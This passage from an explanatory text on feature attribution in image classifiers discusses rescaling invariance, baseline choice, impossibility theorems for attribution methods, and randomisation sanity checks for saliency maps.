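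In the toy network, the hard top's activation rises from 2 to 4. Its weight falls from 1.5 to 0.75 in the sports car logit and goes from −1 to −0.5 in the convertible logit. Its influence on the margin is now 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

| Unit | Activation | Influence on margin | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard top, original | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Hard top, rescaled | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Soft top | 0 | −2 | 0 |

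Before the change, the hard-top feature had the largest influence in the network. Now the soft-top feature has the largest influence in absolute value, even though the logits for every photograph are the same. This follows from the definitions alone.

The axioms for distributional influence allow a unit's influence to change when the unit is rescaled. Slice invariance, as Leino and colleagues state it, applies only if the unit still computes the same function of the image, and the rescaled unit computes twice the original function. Linear agreement requires the change because the unit's weight has halved.

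A feature map's influence is a slope, so it depends on the scale of the map's activations. VGG-16's predictions don't fix the scales of the 512 feature maps at conv4_1, and therefore don't determine which map has the most influence on the choice of "sports car" over "convertible". Rescaling the maps could change which one has the most influence without changing the predictions.

Any measure that multiplies the slope by an activation avoids this problem, because the two changes cancel. These measures include the contributions in the table, conductance, and Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps. Setting a unit to zero also avoids it, since zero stays zero when doubled.

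*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how unreliable a score that depends on scale can be. Asiaee used two scores to rank the units in the last hidden layer of two image classifiers and kept the top half under each, then rescaled every unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and ranked them again. The first score was the variance of a unit's activation across images, and the second was that variance multiplied by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights. The table gives the overlap between the units kept before and after rescaling, measured as the number kept both times divided by the number kept at least once.

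| Classifier | Variance alone | Variance and outgoing weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 256 units | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| ResNet-56, 64 units | 0.374 | 1.000 | 0.356 |

Ranking units by variance was no more consistent than choosing them at random. Asiaee didn't test influence, but a unit's influence on the margin in this layer is the difference between two of its outgoing weights, so random rescaling would scramble that ranking too.

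A unit's contribution can also change when the network's output doesn't. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, which preserves the output. If we do this to the original hard-top unit, each copy contributes 2.5 points to the margin, and switching off one copy leaves a margin of 2.5. Someone who tests one unit at a time would find the hard top half as important as before. To get 5 again, we have to find all the units that respond to hard tops and add up their contributions.

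Concept methods can also depend on the scale of the activations. The factorisation behind the beagle concepts minimises the squared error over all units, so doubling one unit's activations makes errors on that unit count four times as much. The procedure may then find a different set of ten concepts, even though the network's predictions are unchanged.

### Moving the zero point

A contribution also depends on the zero point from which we measure it. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. To make a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same predictions for corresponding images.

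The two networks had identical gradients, but multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gave a different map for each, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Zero is black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. With the darkest value in the data as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks.

Kindermans and colleagues made that baseline fail too, by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of the same number. The pattern showed up in the heat maps because the images had changed while the baseline had stayed uniform. If we add the checkerboard to the baseline as well, the difference between image and baseline is the same as before, and so is the credit. A baseline should therefore represent something definite, such as a black photograph, and whenever we transform the images, we should transform the baseline in the same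 way.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The altered networks discussed so far make the same predictions as the originals on every image. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) address the harder question of how much a feature's attribution reveals about what the model would do if that feature changed.

Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

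There are two further conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this second condition.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value for the feature, some model has both. For example, suppose the margin depends only on a hard-top activation, which is 2 on this photograph and 0 at the baseline. In one model, the margin rises steadily from 0 to 5 as the activation goes from 0 to 2. In another, it rises from 0 to 6 at an activation of 1, then falls to 5 at 2. Completeness gives the hard-top feature an attribution of 5 in both models, but increasing the activation slightly above 2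 would raise the margin in the first and lower it in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for telling two such behaviours apart from the attribution alone can beat a coin toss, when a rule is scored by adding its worst-case chances of a correct answer for each behaviour. A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing a feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the output ignores the feature. The result also applies to the margin, because the margin is a function of the image too.

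This result describes the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the methods could show which direction to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

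Each feature in the image test was a single pixel, and few people use a heat map to ask about one pixel, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. With a ResNet-50 on the FunnyBirds images, where the features were whole body parts, integrated gradients passed 98% of the comparisons between species.

The theorems don't cover linear models, where the attributions reveal the weights. The margin is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so this exception covers the final step of an image classifier but not the layers before it. The theorems also don't cover the gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, where complete and linear methods can fail. This supports Leino and colleagues' earlier decision not to require completeness of a measure of sensitivity.

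The theorems also don't rule out testing a model by running it many times. In an example with a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect the output's sensitivity to the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

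*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different theorem, about features that tend to occur together. No ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If most sports cars have both a hard top and a low body, one trained network may rely more on the top and another on the body. The faithful rankings for the two networks must then differ. That is a problem for learning about cars from a single network, but not for finding out how that network chooses.

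### Randomising the network

An attribution can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a variation, they randomised only one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers, and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

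The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they should when layers were made random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in one photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once. People who judge such maps by eye could easily miss these changes.

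Many researchers took the test as grounds for rejecting guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the result depends on the task. When an image contains only a handwritten digit, a good map may highlight the digit whether the network is trained or random, because there is nothing else to highlight. They built a task in which each image combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

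Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a more serious problem with using the test to rank methods. A map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, since two noise maps have nothing in common. A good map should stay partly the same, because randomising the top layers leaves the strongest activations below them in place, and these will probably still contribute most to the output. In a ResNet, signals also bypass the randomised layer through skip connections, and the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. When Binder and colleagues instead tested the methods by blurring the most highlighted regions, guided backpropagation substantially outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients, which had scored better on randomisation.

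*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. This seems right, because a map that doesn't depend on the network can't explain it. But a map can pass the test and still explain little, especially about how the network tells similar classes apart. Grad-CAM passes, but its maps for the blue grosbeak and the Grandala are almost identical.

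### Not unique, but still informative

An attribution that isn't unique can still be informative about the particular network being studied. The rescaled hard-top unit's influence of 1.25 is correct for its network, because raising the unit's activation by one point raises the margin by 1.25. Anyone who also knows the activation can work out the contribution of 5. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the network now relies more on soft tops. The wheel's 8 points in the sports car logit, by contrast, give no information about the choice between sports car and convertible.

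Asiaee's results suggest that arbitrary scales do little harm in networks that nobody has deliberately rescaled. Asiaee removed half of the small network's units, swapped activations between images, and checked whether the reduced and original networks still chose the same class. They agreed in 67.5% of cases when the score included the outgoing weights, and in 66.6% when it used variance alone. The strongest rescaling widened this gap from about 1 percentage point to 13. The success of Leino and colleagues' experts also suggests that influence finds useful units in VGG-16 as it was trained, although the network's predictions don't guarantee this.

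Where possible, it is still better to use quantities that these alterations don't change. For two similar classes, such a quantity is the contribution to the difference between the logits, measured from a baseline with a clear meaning and summed over units that serve the same function. Bilodeau and colleagues also advise stating exactly what one wants to know. For example, "How important is the hard top?" could mean at least three things. Influence measures whether a slightly stronger activation would raise the margin. Setting the unit to zero shows how much of the margin would disappear without it. Finding out whether the network would still predict "sports car" if the car had a soft top requires editing the photograph.

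An advantage of edited photographs is that every network with the same predictions must respond to them in the same way. Pasting a baseball onto a grey whale would produce "great white shark" in any version of InceptionV1 rewritten without changing its output. The edit therefore can't show which units produce the effect, because a rewritten version might split the shark detector's computation among several units.
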